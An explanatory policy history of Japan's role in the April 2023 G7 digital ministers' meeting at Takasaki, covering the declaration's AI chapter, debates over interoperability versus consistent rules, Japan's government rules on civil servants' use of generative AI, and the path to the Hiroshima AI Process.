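# Japan's Digital Agency and the April 2023 G7 digital ministers' meeting on AI in Takasaki

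## What was the Takasaki meeting, and what part did the Digital Agency play?

Japan hosted the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April 2023, during its year as chair of the Group of Seven (G7). OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT five months earlier. The ministers adopted a declaration on digital policy with a chapter on artificial intelligence, and they agreed to hold further talks on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. Three weeks later, at their summit in Hiroshima, the G7 leaders turned those talks into the Hiroshima AI Process, which later produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers.

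Three Japanese bodies ran the meeting jointly, and their ministers co-chaired it. Taro Kono headed the Digital Agency, which runs digital government and leads on policy on cross-border data. Takeaki Matsumoto headed the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), whose remit includes telecommunications, and Yasutoshi Nishimura headed the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). At Takasaki, Kono focused on data. The Japanese government's own papers suggest that the text on AI was mainly MIC's work rather than the Digital Agency's.

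### How a G7 ministerial meeting works

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. The group has no founding treaty, court or permanent secretariat. The chair passes to a different member each year, and that country sets the agenda and hosts the meetings. At a ministerial meeting, the ministers for one field agree by consensus on a text that their officials have mostly negotiated beforehand. The text is a political statement, so parliaments do not ratify it and members cannot sue each other for ignoring it. It has effects only if governments choose to act on it at home or later G7 texts build on it.

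In 2023 Japan held G7 ministerial meetings in fourteen fields, and ministers in ten of them had met at least once before the leaders gathered in Hiroshima on 19 May. According to *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma*, a white paper chapter by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the leaders drew on the ministers' results in their communiqué, approved the new data body that the ministers had agreed on, and ordered the talks on generative AI.

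The G7 ministers met at G Messe Gunma, a convention centre in Takasaki. Japan also invited India, Indonesia and Ukraine. *G7デジタル・技術大臣会合/G7広島サミット* (2023), a set of briefing slides from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists five international bodies: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the International Telecommunication Union, the World Bank, the United Nations and the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia. The ministers discussed six themes, which the ministry's *Results of G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023) lists with their results.

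| Theme | Main result | Annex to the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border data flows | A new international arrangement to put Japan's data policy into practice | 1 |
| Secure and resilient digital infrastructure | A vision for mobile networks after 5G, and an action plan on resilient networks | 2 and 3 |
| Internet governance | An action plan for an open and secure internet | 4 |
| Emerging technologies | Cooperation on security in supply chains, including more openness about software components | None |
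| Responsible AI and global AI governance | An action plan on interoperability, and talks on generative AI | 5 |
| Digital competition | An exchange on competition law, and a competition summit in autumn 2023 | None |

Interoperability, in the fifth row, means that different countries' AI rules and tools can work together without being identical. AI was one of several subjects in the declaration, taking up ten of its 59 paragraphs and one of its five annexes. But talk of ChatGPT dominated the meeting itself, according to a Yomiuri Shimbun report that Asia News Network (2023) carried two days later. The report cited a person present who said every minister spoke about AI.

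### From Takamatsu to Takasaki

Japan had already brought AI to the G7 in April 2016, when the group's information and communications technology ministers met in Takamatsu, again with Japan as chair. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research group based in Washington, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had urged his government to develop AI policies that could become the basis of a global standard. At the meeting, Japan's communications minister put forward eight basic principles and proposed international rules to keep AI networks under human control and protect dignity and privacy.

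The MIC official Yoichi Iida later chaired the Hiroshima AI Process working group. His *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024) traces international work on AI from 2017. The G7 took up "human-centric AI" under Italy's chairmanship that year and a common vision for AI under Canada's in 2018. The OECD convened a group of experts, and its members adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019. These consist of five values (benefit to people and the planet, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, accountability) and five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and job transitions. A month later, the G20, a wider group that includes China and India, adopted its own AI principles under Japan's chairmanship. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative with G7 support, followed in 2020. It ran projects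 and did not write rules.

Iida was describing his own ministry's role, and the order of events does not show how much of the OECD text came from Japan's eight principles. But the history explains why the Takasaki ministers could agree on wording on AI at short notice. They already had an agreed set of principles and two organisations, the OECD and GPAI, that could take on further work.

The G7 ministers had no agreed response to ChatGPT. After its release in November 2022, the chatbot spread faster than governments could form a view of it. Italy temporarily banned it in spring 2023, saying OpenAI had collected personal data unlawfully. The EU was drafting a general law on AI. Japan had taken no direct steps to regulate the technology, and its government was only then setting up a process to discuss it.

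The AI Strategy Team, one part of that machinery, first met on 24 April, five days before the ministers did. It was a group of officials from across the government under Hideki Murai, a special adviser to the prime minister. The minutes, Cabinet Office's *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), record a 25-minute meeting in which the officials discussed what civil servants should watch for when using ChatGPT, went through examples of use in the ministries, and heard about preparations for the G7.

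The team's handling of two of these items shows that, before the meeting began, MIC was responsible for the diplomacy on AI and the Digital Agency for the rules on officials' own use of it. MIC explained where AI would fit into the Takasaki G7 agenda, and the minutes list Iida as the briefer. On ChatGPT in government offices, the team settled on an approach under existing security rules and passed the matter to the executive board of the Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society, a cross-ministry committee attached to the Digital Agency.

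### Who handled AI at Takasaki

MIC's white paper names Matsumoto, Kono and Nishimura as co-chairs but does not list which sessions each one chaired, and the Digital Agency's results page does not identify who chaired the AI discussion.

Most of the surrounding evidence favours Matsumoto. The Japanese Cabinet Office's summary of the AI outcome, *G７デジタル・技術大臣会合の閣僚宣言における「責任あるAIとAIガバナンス」のポイント*, ends with remarks from the chair's press conference, all of them his. He said that the G7 now shared a view on the importance of interoperability, that it would quickly set up a forum on generative AI, and that it should speed up its discussions and send a strong message. He was also the minister reporters quoted on AI. In another Yomiuri report, published abroad by The Spokesman-Review as *G-7 digital ministers pledge to promote safe, ‘responsible AI’*, he spoke of encouraging AI's development while recognising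 the need for appropriate rules.

Later arrangements followed the same lines. When MIC launched the Hiroshima working group a month after Takasaki, in cooperation with the other two bodies, its members were the national delegates who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting, so that part had evidently been negotiated separately. When the G7 digital ministers met again by video on 1 December 2023, the division was now explicit. According to METI's *G7 Digital & Tech Ministers’ Meeting Held* (2023), Junji Suzuki, who had succeeded Matsumoto at MIC, chaired the discussion of AI, and Kono chaired the discussion of data flows. The ministers adopted a separate statement on each subject. MIC published the AI statement on its website, and the Digital Agency published the data flows statement on its own. The December roles don't prove that the ministries divided the subjects the same way in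 April, but it is unlikely that they swapped them in between.

METI's part in the AI work focused more on industry. In December, Nishimura discussed the guidelines for businesses that METI was drafting with MIC, making it easier for AI companies to operate across borders, and public support for AI development in Japan.

In a message on the meeting's website, Kono discussed only one topic in any detail, Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), Japan's policy of letting data cross borders under safeguards for privacy, security and intellectual property. He did not mention AI. On 28 April, parliamentary duties kept him from a session at a preparatory conference, so a robot built in his likeness spoke in his place about DFFT and the need to scrap rules requiring fax machines and floppy disks.

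Kono's closing statement, in *April 30th Press Conference*, was again mostly about data. Near the end, he cited generative AI as a reason to take data policy seriously. He argued that DFFT mattered more than ever because a system that draws on data tainted by misinformation can spread fake news, and careless handling of data can expose personal information. The argument is loose, because rules on when data may cross a border do little about false material in the data a model learns from. They are more relevant to privacy and to AI developers' demand for large amounts of data from many countries.

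His bilateral meetings give a finer measure. Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gumma* (2023) has a summary of each of the seven. Data flows came up in all of them. AI appears in four:

- With Canada's Francis Bilodeau, Kono exchanged views on generative AI and its ethical use, and on the government's role in making new technologies safe for everyone.
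- With Valentino Valentini of Italy, the next G7 chair, he discussed generative AI alongside possible cooperation on SPID, Italy's digital identity system.
- With the American ambassador for cyberspace, Nathaniel Fick, the subject was the use of emerging technologies, generative AI among them.
- With Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission, AI came at the end of a long list that included electronic invoices, digital education and labour shortages.

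The agency's summaries of Kono's talks with India, Germany and the United Kingdom contain no reference to AI. Kono and the British minister, Paul Scully, talked about identity systems and a partnership between the two countries' digital government agencies. The summaries are short, and AI may have come up without being included, but they show which topics the agency thought worth recording.

### The data agreement

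For the Digital Agency, the main outcome of the Takasaki meeting was the decision to create the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP), an international body to put DFFT into practice. The Japan Times (2023) also listed smoother data flows among Japan's key goals for the meeting. Abe had proposed DFFT at Davos in 2019, and the G20 endorsed it in Osaka that year. The G7 adopted a roadmap under the British chair in 2021 and an action plan under the German chair in 2022, but it still had no standing body to do the work.

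It was meant to address problems that companies with customers abroad often face. Some countries require firms to store data locally, governments differ in how far they may demand access to private data, and a transfer that satisfies one privacy law may breach another. Kono listed four areas of work: data localisation, trust in government access, cooperation between regulators, and data sharing across companies and borders. Japan also proposed an international database of data rules and a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial space) for new privacy technology.

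He promised that the IAP would be the world's first international organisation on data to combine governments and the private sector with a permanent secretariat, and he wanted it in place within a year. The timetable more or less held, but the result was smaller than a new organisation. The Digital Agency's *Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)* places both the arrangement and its secretariat at the OECD. An existing committee of member governments makes the decisions, and working groups of officials, experts and other interested parties advise it. In the data statement from their meeting of 1 December 2023, the G7 (2023) ministers welcomed talks on building the IAP into the OECD's programme on data policy. That same month, the OECD set up a DFFT Expert Community under its Digital Policy Committee, according to the McCain Institute's *Data Free Flow with Trust*.

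Kono (2025) defended the design in *Data Free Flow With Trust*. He wrote that companies and universities hold most of the technical knowledge of data, so a forum of governments alone would not be enough, and that several small groups on particular topics suit a fast-moving field better than one huge conference. This is a reasonable argument for working groups, but an OECD advisory body is not the organisation he had announced. The Expert Community remains active. OECD's *Cross-border data flows* describes it as a place where interested parties can contribute to practical solutions, and in December 2025 the G7 data protection authorities cited its work among international efforts on DFFT.

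### Rules for the government's own use of AI

In the spring of 2023, the agency's own AI work concerned Japanese civil servants. Kono was keen on the technology. In a May interview, published by the South China Morning Post as *He's the guy pushing Japan to embrace AI*, he argued that a country with a shrinking population need not fear robots taking jobs. He added that users should be careful, since ChatGPT had misidentified him as the prime minister when he asked it who he was.

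The AI Strategy Team had passed the question of officials' use of ChatGPT and similar tools to the executive board. On 8 May 2023, eight days after the Takasaki meeting, the board adopted an agreement on it. Digital Agency's *The 8th Meeting for the Promotion of a Digital Society Executive Meeting* (2023) shows that the board adopted the agreement in writing, with no other item on the agenda. The board revised the agreement on 15 September 2023 and again on 25 March 2025. The last version, Digital Agency's *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ（第2.1版）* (2025), classifies services by type of contract.

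The first kind is a service that anyone can use after accepting standard terms, such as ChatGPT at the time. A ministry can rarely negotiate special security conditions with the provider, so officials may not enter any information that must be kept confidential. They need approval under their ministry's rules to enter other information. Using such a service without approval, known as shadow IT, breaks those rules whatever information they enter.

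Under an individual contract with a provider, officials could also use some information from the middle grade of the government's confidentiality scale, but under stricter conditions. The ministry had to analyse the risks, make clear that the service used AI, settle who was responsible for reusing its output, limit the users at first, log prompts and answers, and collect feedback. It also needed the consent of a cross-government group, originally the AI Strategy Team. The main purpose of the 2025 revision was to name the body that had taken over the team's role.

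In May 2025 the same board absorbed the agreement into a fuller guideline on buying and using generative AI, which applied in full to systems from fiscal year 2026. A second version, Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), followed on 12 June 2026 and has been in force since 1 September. The Japanese text, Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), formally abolishes the ChatGPT agreement but keeps its central rule that, in principle, no confidential information goes into services on standard terms. The guideline does not cover systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information.

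Much of the rest is new. Each ministry must have a chief AI officer, who reports roughly every quarter to an advisory board whose secretariat is the Digital Agency. To help judge whether a planned use is high-risk, the officer asks whether an error could do serious harm, for instance to people's rights or safety, whether the general public will use the system or only people able to judge its answers, and whether a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. A tool that answers emails automatically, with nobody reading the replies first, counts as high-risk. Projects that are likely high-risk go to the board for advice, but the ministry's officer makes the final classification.

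The 2025 edition covered only systems that generate text. The 2026 edition extends to voice and images, and applies the same system of oversight to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. If staff can build their own agents, a ministry must either restrict those that act without a human judging their output or require staff to report them before using them.

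## What did the ministers agree about AI, and what was left out?

The AI chapter of the Takasaki declaration (paragraphs 39 to 48) contains few new commitments. The ministers reaffirmed the OECD AI Principles, backed international technical standards and planned talks on generative AI. They also accepted that each member would regulate AI in its own way, and made interoperability their shared aim. Drafts from two weeks earlier had gone further, with a goal of consistent AI rules across the G7.

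### Promises, plans and shared views

The declaration is not legally binding, but it uses stronger verbs for what the ministers undertook to do than for what they only agreed was true or desirable.

The firmest wording is in paragraphs 42, 44 and 48 of the G7 text. The ministers reaffirmed their commitment to promote "human-centric and trustworthy AI" based on the OECD principles. They committed to helping a wide range of people, especially from small firms, start-ups and academia, take part in the organisations that write technical standards. They also resolved to promote international standards and endorsed the action plan in Annex 5. In paragraph 42, they opposed the use of AI to undermine democratic values, suppress free expression or threaten human rights, but did not name any offenders or countermeasures.

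The ministers also planned to support the OECD's work on mapping what different AI frameworks have in common (paragraph 43) and to convene talks on generative AI (paragraph 47).

The rest is opinion or background. Paragraphs 39 to 41 recall earlier G7 and OECD work and call for attention to standards. In paragraph 43 the ministers stressed the importance of interoperability between AI governance frameworks, while recognising that approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". In paragraph 45 they said that AI policies and regulations should protect human rights, privacy and personal data, and should be "risk-based and forward-looking". In paragraph 46 they added that rules should suit the context, including sector, region and local culture. Governments that want one general AI law and those that prefer separate guidance for banks and hospitals could both cite these paragraphs.

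Paragraph 47 had the most consequences, because the G7 leaders took up its plan for talks three weeks later. The ministers recognised a need to "take stock in the near term" of generative AI, and listed five topics that the talks "could include":

- governance
- intellectual property, including copyright
- transparency
- disinformation, including manipulation by foreign states or groups
- responsible use of the technology

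Personal data is not on the list, although Italy had banned ChatGPT over it and lifted the ban only the day before the meeting. The list was open-ended, so the ministers had not ruled the subject out, and paragraph 45 covers privacy in general terms.

The Japanese government presented the timing as more urgent than the English text of the G7 declaration does. In the Japanese version, the ministers were to take stock "promptly" (早急に). The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications wrote in its English summary that they planned to convene the talks "as soon as possible". The English version of paragraph 47 contains no date for the talks.

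The AI chapter also has no budget or deadline. The ministers did not ask AI developers to do anything in this chapter, such as test a model before release or report accidents. Elsewhere in the declaration, they did set dates for their plans, scheduling a competition summit for autumn 2023 and planning to present a report on disinformation at a UN meeting in Kyoto that year.

In *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington after the Hiroshima summit, CSIS fellow Hiroki Habuka observed that the G7 ministers and leaders had worried more about harmful content than about risks inherent in AI, such as systems whose behaviour nobody can predict or explain.

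### The five points of Annex 5

The annex is a page long. In it the G7 ministers set out five points:

1. **Support for tools.** They supported interoperable "tools for trustworthy AI", a term that covers regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks, technical standards and assurance techniques such as audits. This point contains no action.
2. **Standards.** They resolved to make people more aware of international work on AI standards, to help them learn how to take part in it, and to encourage the adoption of the standards.
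3. **A workshop or roundtable.** Experts and innovators from G7 members would discuss risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes. The agenda covered obstacles to adopting trustworthy AI, help for small firms that operate internationally, cross-border collaboration, and the benefits of regulation, voluntary frameworks and standards.
4. **International organisations.** They welcomed work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO on metrics and tools, and intended to cooperate more closely on the policy needs that AI, including generative AI, would bring.
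5. **Other countries.** They would seek closer engagement with developing and emerging economies, so that these adopt and apply the OECD AI Principles.

The workshop is the one specific event in the plan, and the ministers wrote only that they would "endeavor" to promote dialogue through it. The other points set general directions for work, and a government could claim to have followed most of them by continuing what its officials already did at the OECD and in standards bodies.

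### What interoperability would mean for a company

The ministers did not define interoperability, but a hypothetical case shows what it could mean. Suppose a firm in Osaka makes AI software that controls the pressure in city water networks, and wants to sell it in the United States and France. The firm writes one risk assessment that records what could fail, how likely and how harmful each failure would be, how often the software missed a leak in tests, and who can override it.

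In the United States, the firm could use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under it, a company judges each system by how large a possible harm is and how likely it is, so the Osaka assessment already has the right form. Customers may ask to see the assessment, but the framework does not require the firm to produce one.

An international standard would help with the test results. A joint committee of two standards bodies, ISO and IEC, works on AI standards, including methods for measuring how well a machine-learning system classifies things. If the firm tests its leak detector by such a method, engineers in Ohio and Lyon can interpret the error rate the same way.

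In France the firm would face the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft in 2023. The draft sorted AI systems into four risk categories according to their purpose and who used them. Software for infrastructure on which people's lives or health depend was high-risk, so the firm would have legal duties even if it calculated that a failure was very unlikely.

If these frameworks are interoperable, the firm can reuse its failure analysis and test results in France and add only what else the EU requires. Otherwise, it may have to repeat the work because the two sides define a risk or measure an error differently. The practical case for interoperability is that it can avoid this repetition while leaving each government's rules in place.

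The ministers did not promise identical rules, which would go much further by giving the firm the same duties in both markets. They also did not promise mutual recognition, under which the rules could still differ but the French authorities would accept an approval from abroad in place of their own check.

Habuka had used "interoperability" in a stronger sense. In *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, published by CSIS in February 2023, he described cross-border interoperability as a mechanism by which a certification or impact assessment required in one country could also be used in another, which is close to mutual recognition. He considered it the most ambitious of three possible steps, after sharing incidents and good practice and then agreeing on standards. He thought it was too early to discuss the details because most of the national rules did not yet exist.

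After the meeting, Habuka concluded that the G7 had not tried to harmonise its members' approaches. He supported this with a shortened quotation that makes it seem as if the "common vision and goal" of trustworthy AI may vary. In the declaration, members share the goal and only the approaches and instruments may vary, so his conclusion still holds.

He also pointed out that the G7 texts encourage international standards but do not explain how these relate to law. This matters for the Osaka firm because a company can meet a standard and still face conflicting legal demands if a country's regulations and liability rules don't fit it. Some questions are also hard to settle by technical measurement alone. Whether a system is fair, for example, depends partly on what the people affected by it consider fair.

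### The wording that disappeared

Japan had wanted more than the ministers agreed. The Japan Times reported that Matsumoto, the MIC minister, told reporters on 7 April that Japan would like to lead the discussion so that the "analysis and verification" of AI could go ahead under an international framework.

Drafts of the ministers' texts reached the press in mid-April. A Yomiuri Shimbun report of 20 April, republished by Asia News Network as *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023), described an aim of "coherent governance", with members sharing technology and evaluation criteria. The Japan Times reported that the draft also called for faster research into generative AI. In the final AI chapter, the ministers planned only to take stock of generative AI, with analysis from the OECD and practical projects from GPAI.

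The main account of what happened next is the Yomiuri report that Asia News Network carried on 2 May. According to the newspaper, the mid-April drafts included a policy of aiming at consistent AI rules, and negotiators also considered a phrase on assessing and evaluating AI models under common standards, but both were dropped. Its sources said the European side had strongly resisted the policy on consistent rules. At Takasaki, the EU then tried to make talks between governments on AI rules a "long-term goal", and the ministers settled on "interoperability" at Japan's initiative.

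This account relies on one newspaper, the Yomiuri, and its unnamed sources. The paper had obtained the drafts, so its description of the early wording deserves more confidence than its description of who objected and why. It reported resistance to the policy on consistent rules but did not separately explain who removed the phrase on common standards. It presented its explanation of the European motive as a belief, not a confirmed fact.

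The published text fits the account reasonably well, except that it keeps a weaker form of the idea of evaluation across borders. In paragraph 43 the ministers wrote that tools for trustworthy AI "can allow for the comparable assessment and evaluation of AI systems". Countries can produce comparable results using different standards, as long as the results can be converted, whereas common standards would require them all to measure the same way. The ministers also described only what tools can do, without committing any government to evaluate anything.

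The ministers also kept their support for international technical standards, in paragraphs 43 and 44 and in Annex 5. Their disagreement was therefore about whether governments should aim to judge AI by the same criteria and under consistent rules, not about standards in general.

Some of this ambiguity remains because Annex 5 has different titles in different documents. The English title refers to interoperability "between tools for trustworthy AI". The provisional Japanese translation on the website of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications refers to the interoperability of AI governance (AIガバナンスの相互運用性), which sounds like a broader achievement. Paragraph 48 of the Japanese declaration uses both expressions. The Cabinet Office slide on the outcome gives a different English title, which refers to "AI governance frameworks" instead of tools. That title may come from an earlier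 draft, but nothing on the slide confirms this.

The difference matters less than it seems, because the ministers counted regulatory frameworks among the "tools" and wrote about interoperability between governance frameworks in the body of the annex. But a Japanese reader who saw only the title could easily think the G7 had agreed to connect its members' whole systems of AI rules.

### Why the governments disagreed

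The EU was still writing its AI Act. On 27 April, two days before the meeting, its lawmakers reached a preliminary agreement on a new draft that included copyright measures for generative AI, and Vestager expected a political agreement by the end of the year. The Yomiuri's explanation was that the Europeans feared Japan and the United States would hold back the EU's tougher rules. That fear was reasonable, because a G7 promise of consistency would have given the more cautious governments an argument for softening the Act before it passed.

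France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told Reuters that pausing AI development was the wrong response and that innovation should continue within guardrails set by democracies. He also expected the EU law to include exceptions for small developers (*G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say*, Reuters report in Atoll Times, 2023).

There is less evidence on the American position. The Yomiuri grouped the United States with Japan as cautious about regulation, but quoted no American official on the wording. The United States was home to many of the leading AI companies and relied mostly on voluntary guidance and rules for particular sectors, although the Justice Department and other agencies had begun to monitor AI. Habuka thought the country might move closer to the European model if Congress passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in 2022. Congress had not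 passed a general AI law, so American negotiators had a practical reason to avoid promising one.

Japan wanted to spare companies the cost of conflicting national rules, and it wanted those rules to be light. A report METI published in 2021 called binding requirements for AI in general "unnecessary at the moment", arguing that detailed law could not keep up with the technology. The alternative was "agile governance", in which companies manage the risks themselves and the government keeps revising its non-binding guidance after consulting those affected.

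On the eve of the Takasaki meeting, METI minister Nishimura said he hoped the ministers would agree on "agile, prompt, and flexible governance" rather than blanket rules set in advance (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023). He had met Vestager that day and said they both recognised the importance of innovation but had not discussed particular methods of regulation in depth.

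The main difficulty was deciding whose rules would become the common ones. Consistent rules on the Japanese model would have required the EU to accept a weaker AI Act, while consistent rules on the EU model would have required Japan and the United States to pass general AI laws. The ministers avoided this choice by making interoperability the goal. Interoperability is useful, as the case of the Osaka firm shows, but it also required no government to change its plans.

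Industry had asked for somewhat more. Five days before the ministers adopted their text, the Tech7, a group of G7 technology industry associations, called for common principles, standards, governance approaches and safeguards across borders. DIGITALEUROPE's *Tech7 Joint Statement* (2023) also asked governments to respect industry-led work on standards, especially at ISO and IEC, and to avoid mandating specific technologies. It asked the G7 to sponsor work at GPAI on shared terminology, and supported cross-border regulatory sandboxes for AI.

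The ministers met the request on standards almost exactly, encouraging "private sector-led" processes in paragraph 43. They also gave GPAI a role in the work on generative AI. They did not include common safeguards, shared terminology or sandboxes in the AI chapter or its annex.

### Two misleading reports of the outcome

Several news reports attributed five principles for AI to the ministers: the rule of law, due process, democracy, respect for human rights, and making use of opportunities for innovation. South China Morning Post's *G7 agree to pursue 'responsible AI' amid rapid spread of ChatGPT use* and The Spokesman-Review presented them as principles for AI and other new technologies. Daily Excelsior's *G7 countries advocate for global AI governance* (2023) went further and described them as "underpinning AI governance".

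The wording comes from paragraph 34, in the chapter on emerging technologies. There the ministers acknowledged a need for agile governance and legal frameworks that put four principles into practice "while harnessing the opportunities of innovation". That last phrase is a condition on the four principles, and the paragraph does not use the number five. METI's *"G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma" Held* (2023) lists "five principles of agile governance" as a result of Nishimura's session on emerging technologies. The reporters may have taken the count from a similar briefing.

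The passage applies to AI as an emerging technology, but it is a general statement about governing new technology, and the AI chapter has its own basis in the OECD principles. Nishimura also got only half of what he wanted, because the ministers endorsed agility but did not say it should replace rules set in advance.

The Reuters headline, that the G7 "should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation", was closer to the text but suggested a new decision. In paragraph 45 the ministers "reassert" that AI policies and regulations should be risk-based, which was already their position, and they did not call on any member to pass a law. The Reuters article also quoted the line that policy instruments may vary. The term "risk-based" committed the ministers to little, because the EU could keep using it for legal categories and NIST for a company's own estimate of harm and its probability.

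## How did the meeting lead to the Hiroshima AI Process?

Much of the G7 leaders' text on AI at Hiroshima closely follows the Takasaki declaration. Paragraph 38 of their communiqué of 20 May 2023 lists the same topics for talks on generative AI and gives the OECD and GPAI the same tasks. But the ministers had only planned to hold talks at some point, whereas the leaders told them to set up the Hiroshima AI Process and set a date for it. The guiding principles and the code of conduct came later, and much of their detail is not based on the Takasaki text.

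### From a plan to an order

*Ｇ７広島サミット* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2023) reproduces the digital paragraphs of the communiqué in English and Japanese. The table compares the English version with the G7 ministers' declaration.

| Subject | Ministers, 30 April | Leaders, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Take stock of generative AI "in the near term" | Take stock "immediately" |
| Talks | "We plan to convene future G7 discussions" | "We task relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process" |
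| Form and date | None | A G7 working group, "by the end of this year" |
| Topics | Governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation, responsible use | The same five |
| OECD and GPAI | Policy analysis by the OECD, practical projects by GPAI | The same, and both cooperate with the new process |
| National differences | "Like-minded approaches" may vary | "Approaches" may vary |
| Who leads work on standards | "Private sector-led multistakeholder processes" | "Multi-stakeholder processes" |
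| Standards and law | Nothing | Work on standards should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks" |
| Evaluation | Tools can make evaluations of AI systems comparable | Nothing |

The leaders' order to the ministers made the biggest practical difference. The Takasaki plan had no deadline, but after Hiroshima the ministers had to set up a working group and deliver results to their leaders. The topics stayed optional because the leaders kept the words "could include".

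The leaders also reworded one item on the list. The ministers had listed disinformation, including foreign information manipulation, but the leaders changed this to foreign information manipulation, including disinformation. Read literally, the new wording leaves out domestic disinformation. The officials don't seem to have read it that narrowly, because the OECD report they later commissioned treated disinformation as a general concern.

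In their language on standards, the leaders dropped the private sector's leading role and added respect for binding law. Both changes would have suited the EU, which was about to give its AI rules legal force, and they fit the Yomiuri's account of European resistance at Takasaki. But the wording does not show who asked for the changes. The communiqué also covered subjects from Ukraine to gender equality, so its drafters had reasons to shorten the ministers' text.

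The digital ministers restored "like-minded" when they met again in December, so its absence in May was probably just editing. They did not restore "private sector-led" in either their September or December statement. This makes a real disagreement over that phrase somewhat more likely, although neither statement has a comparable sentence about who should lead the work on standards.

The leaders also used a weaker verb for the AI action plan (Annex 5) than for the data body that Kono had promoted. They "welcome" the plan but "endorse" the data body, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership.

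The year-end date is ambiguous. In the English text of the communiqué, it follows "for discussions on generative AI", so it seems to apply to the talks. In the Japanese translation, the leaders tell ministers to create the process within the year (年内に創設). According to a Japanese summary of the leaders' session on 19 May, the ministers were to discuss the subject promptly and report their results within the year. MLex's *G7 ministers to discuss AI governance and report results by year-end* (2023) gave the same account in English. Under the Japanese translation, the ministers could have met their deadline by holding one meeting in December. In fact, they started within ten days and had results by the end of the year.

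### The same negotiators

The officials who negotiated the AI text for Takasaki then became the Hiroshima working group, according to briefing slides of 28 June 2023 from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The same people who had argued about consistent rules in the spring therefore drafted principles that summer.

Yoichi Iida of MIC led both the G7's digital and technology working group and the Hiroshima group in 2023, according to his Asia Tech x Singapore conference profile, *Yoichi Iida*. He had chaired the equivalent G7 group in 2016, when Japan first proposed AI principles. He became chair of the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy in November 2019 and still listed that post in June 2024. His OECD role must have made cooperation with the organisation easier, but it also meant that the group was closely tied to the supplier of the analysis it wanted.

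The summit briefly brought in another Japanese ministry. Iida presented the Takasaki results to the AI Strategy Team for MIC on 8 May, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's minutes, *第2回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023). On 22 May, the day after the summit closed, the Foreign Ministry presented the G7 results, although Iida also attended that meeting (Cabinet Office, *第4回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨*, 2023). The change of presenter suggests that diplomats, rather than MIC's negotiators, were in charge of the leaders' text, which could explain some of the changes in wording.

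By 12 July MIC was handling the subject again, and it reported on the working group's second meeting. The team then discussed Japan's stance in the process, but the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第9回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), list this only as an agenda item and do not record the stance.

Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, offers a plausible explanation of what Japan wanted. On this account, Japan recognised that it could neither set standards through market power, like the United States, nor drive global standard-setting, like the EU. It therefore left other governments' rules alone and sought international agreement on the core principles needed to make them compatible. Ichikawa adds that Japan's AI strategy focused more on interoperability than on reducing domestic risks. Only 2.5 percent of the sentences in its 2022 AI strategy dealt with governance, against 65 percent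 in the EU's 2020 white paper. That comparison is rough because strategies and white papers serve different purposes, but the Hiroshima texts do follow the approach Ichikawa describes. They contain common principles and let each government decide whether to use law, voluntary commitments or both.

### From the first meeting to the December framework

On 26 May, MIC minister Takeaki Matsumoto announced that officials would meet four days later. *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week* (Komiya, Reuters, 2023) reported that he hoped to have suggestions for the leaders by the end of the year. On 30 May the working group settled how to proceed and reviewed the OECD's existing discussions.

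Under the plan in MIC's June slides, members would answer a questionnaire, the group would compile the answers and identify the main issues, and officials would then draft and negotiate a text for the ministers to approve. In the questionnaire, G7 governments ranked false information and the manipulation of public opinion as their top concerns about generative AI, according to the Yomiuri report *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (Asia News Network, 2023). OECD staff turned the members' input into a report in July and August. On 4 August Japan's AI Strategy Council, an expert body, published a schedule under which G7 ministers would see an interim report in September.

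The ministers met by video for one hour on 7 September. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023) presented the outcome as a mid-term result, but the ministers made two important decisions in their statement (G7, 2023).

First, they committed to writing guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers. Neither the Takasaki ministers nor the Hiroshima leaders had mentioned a code, so what began as a series of discussions now had to result in instructions for companies. Second, they widened the subject from generative AI to "advanced AI systems". That term also covers foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

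The leaders' list of topics in May still did not include personal data, but the OECD report named it among the members' main concerns. The September statement included ten possible principles for developers. The ministers also said they would keep considering copyright and data protection.

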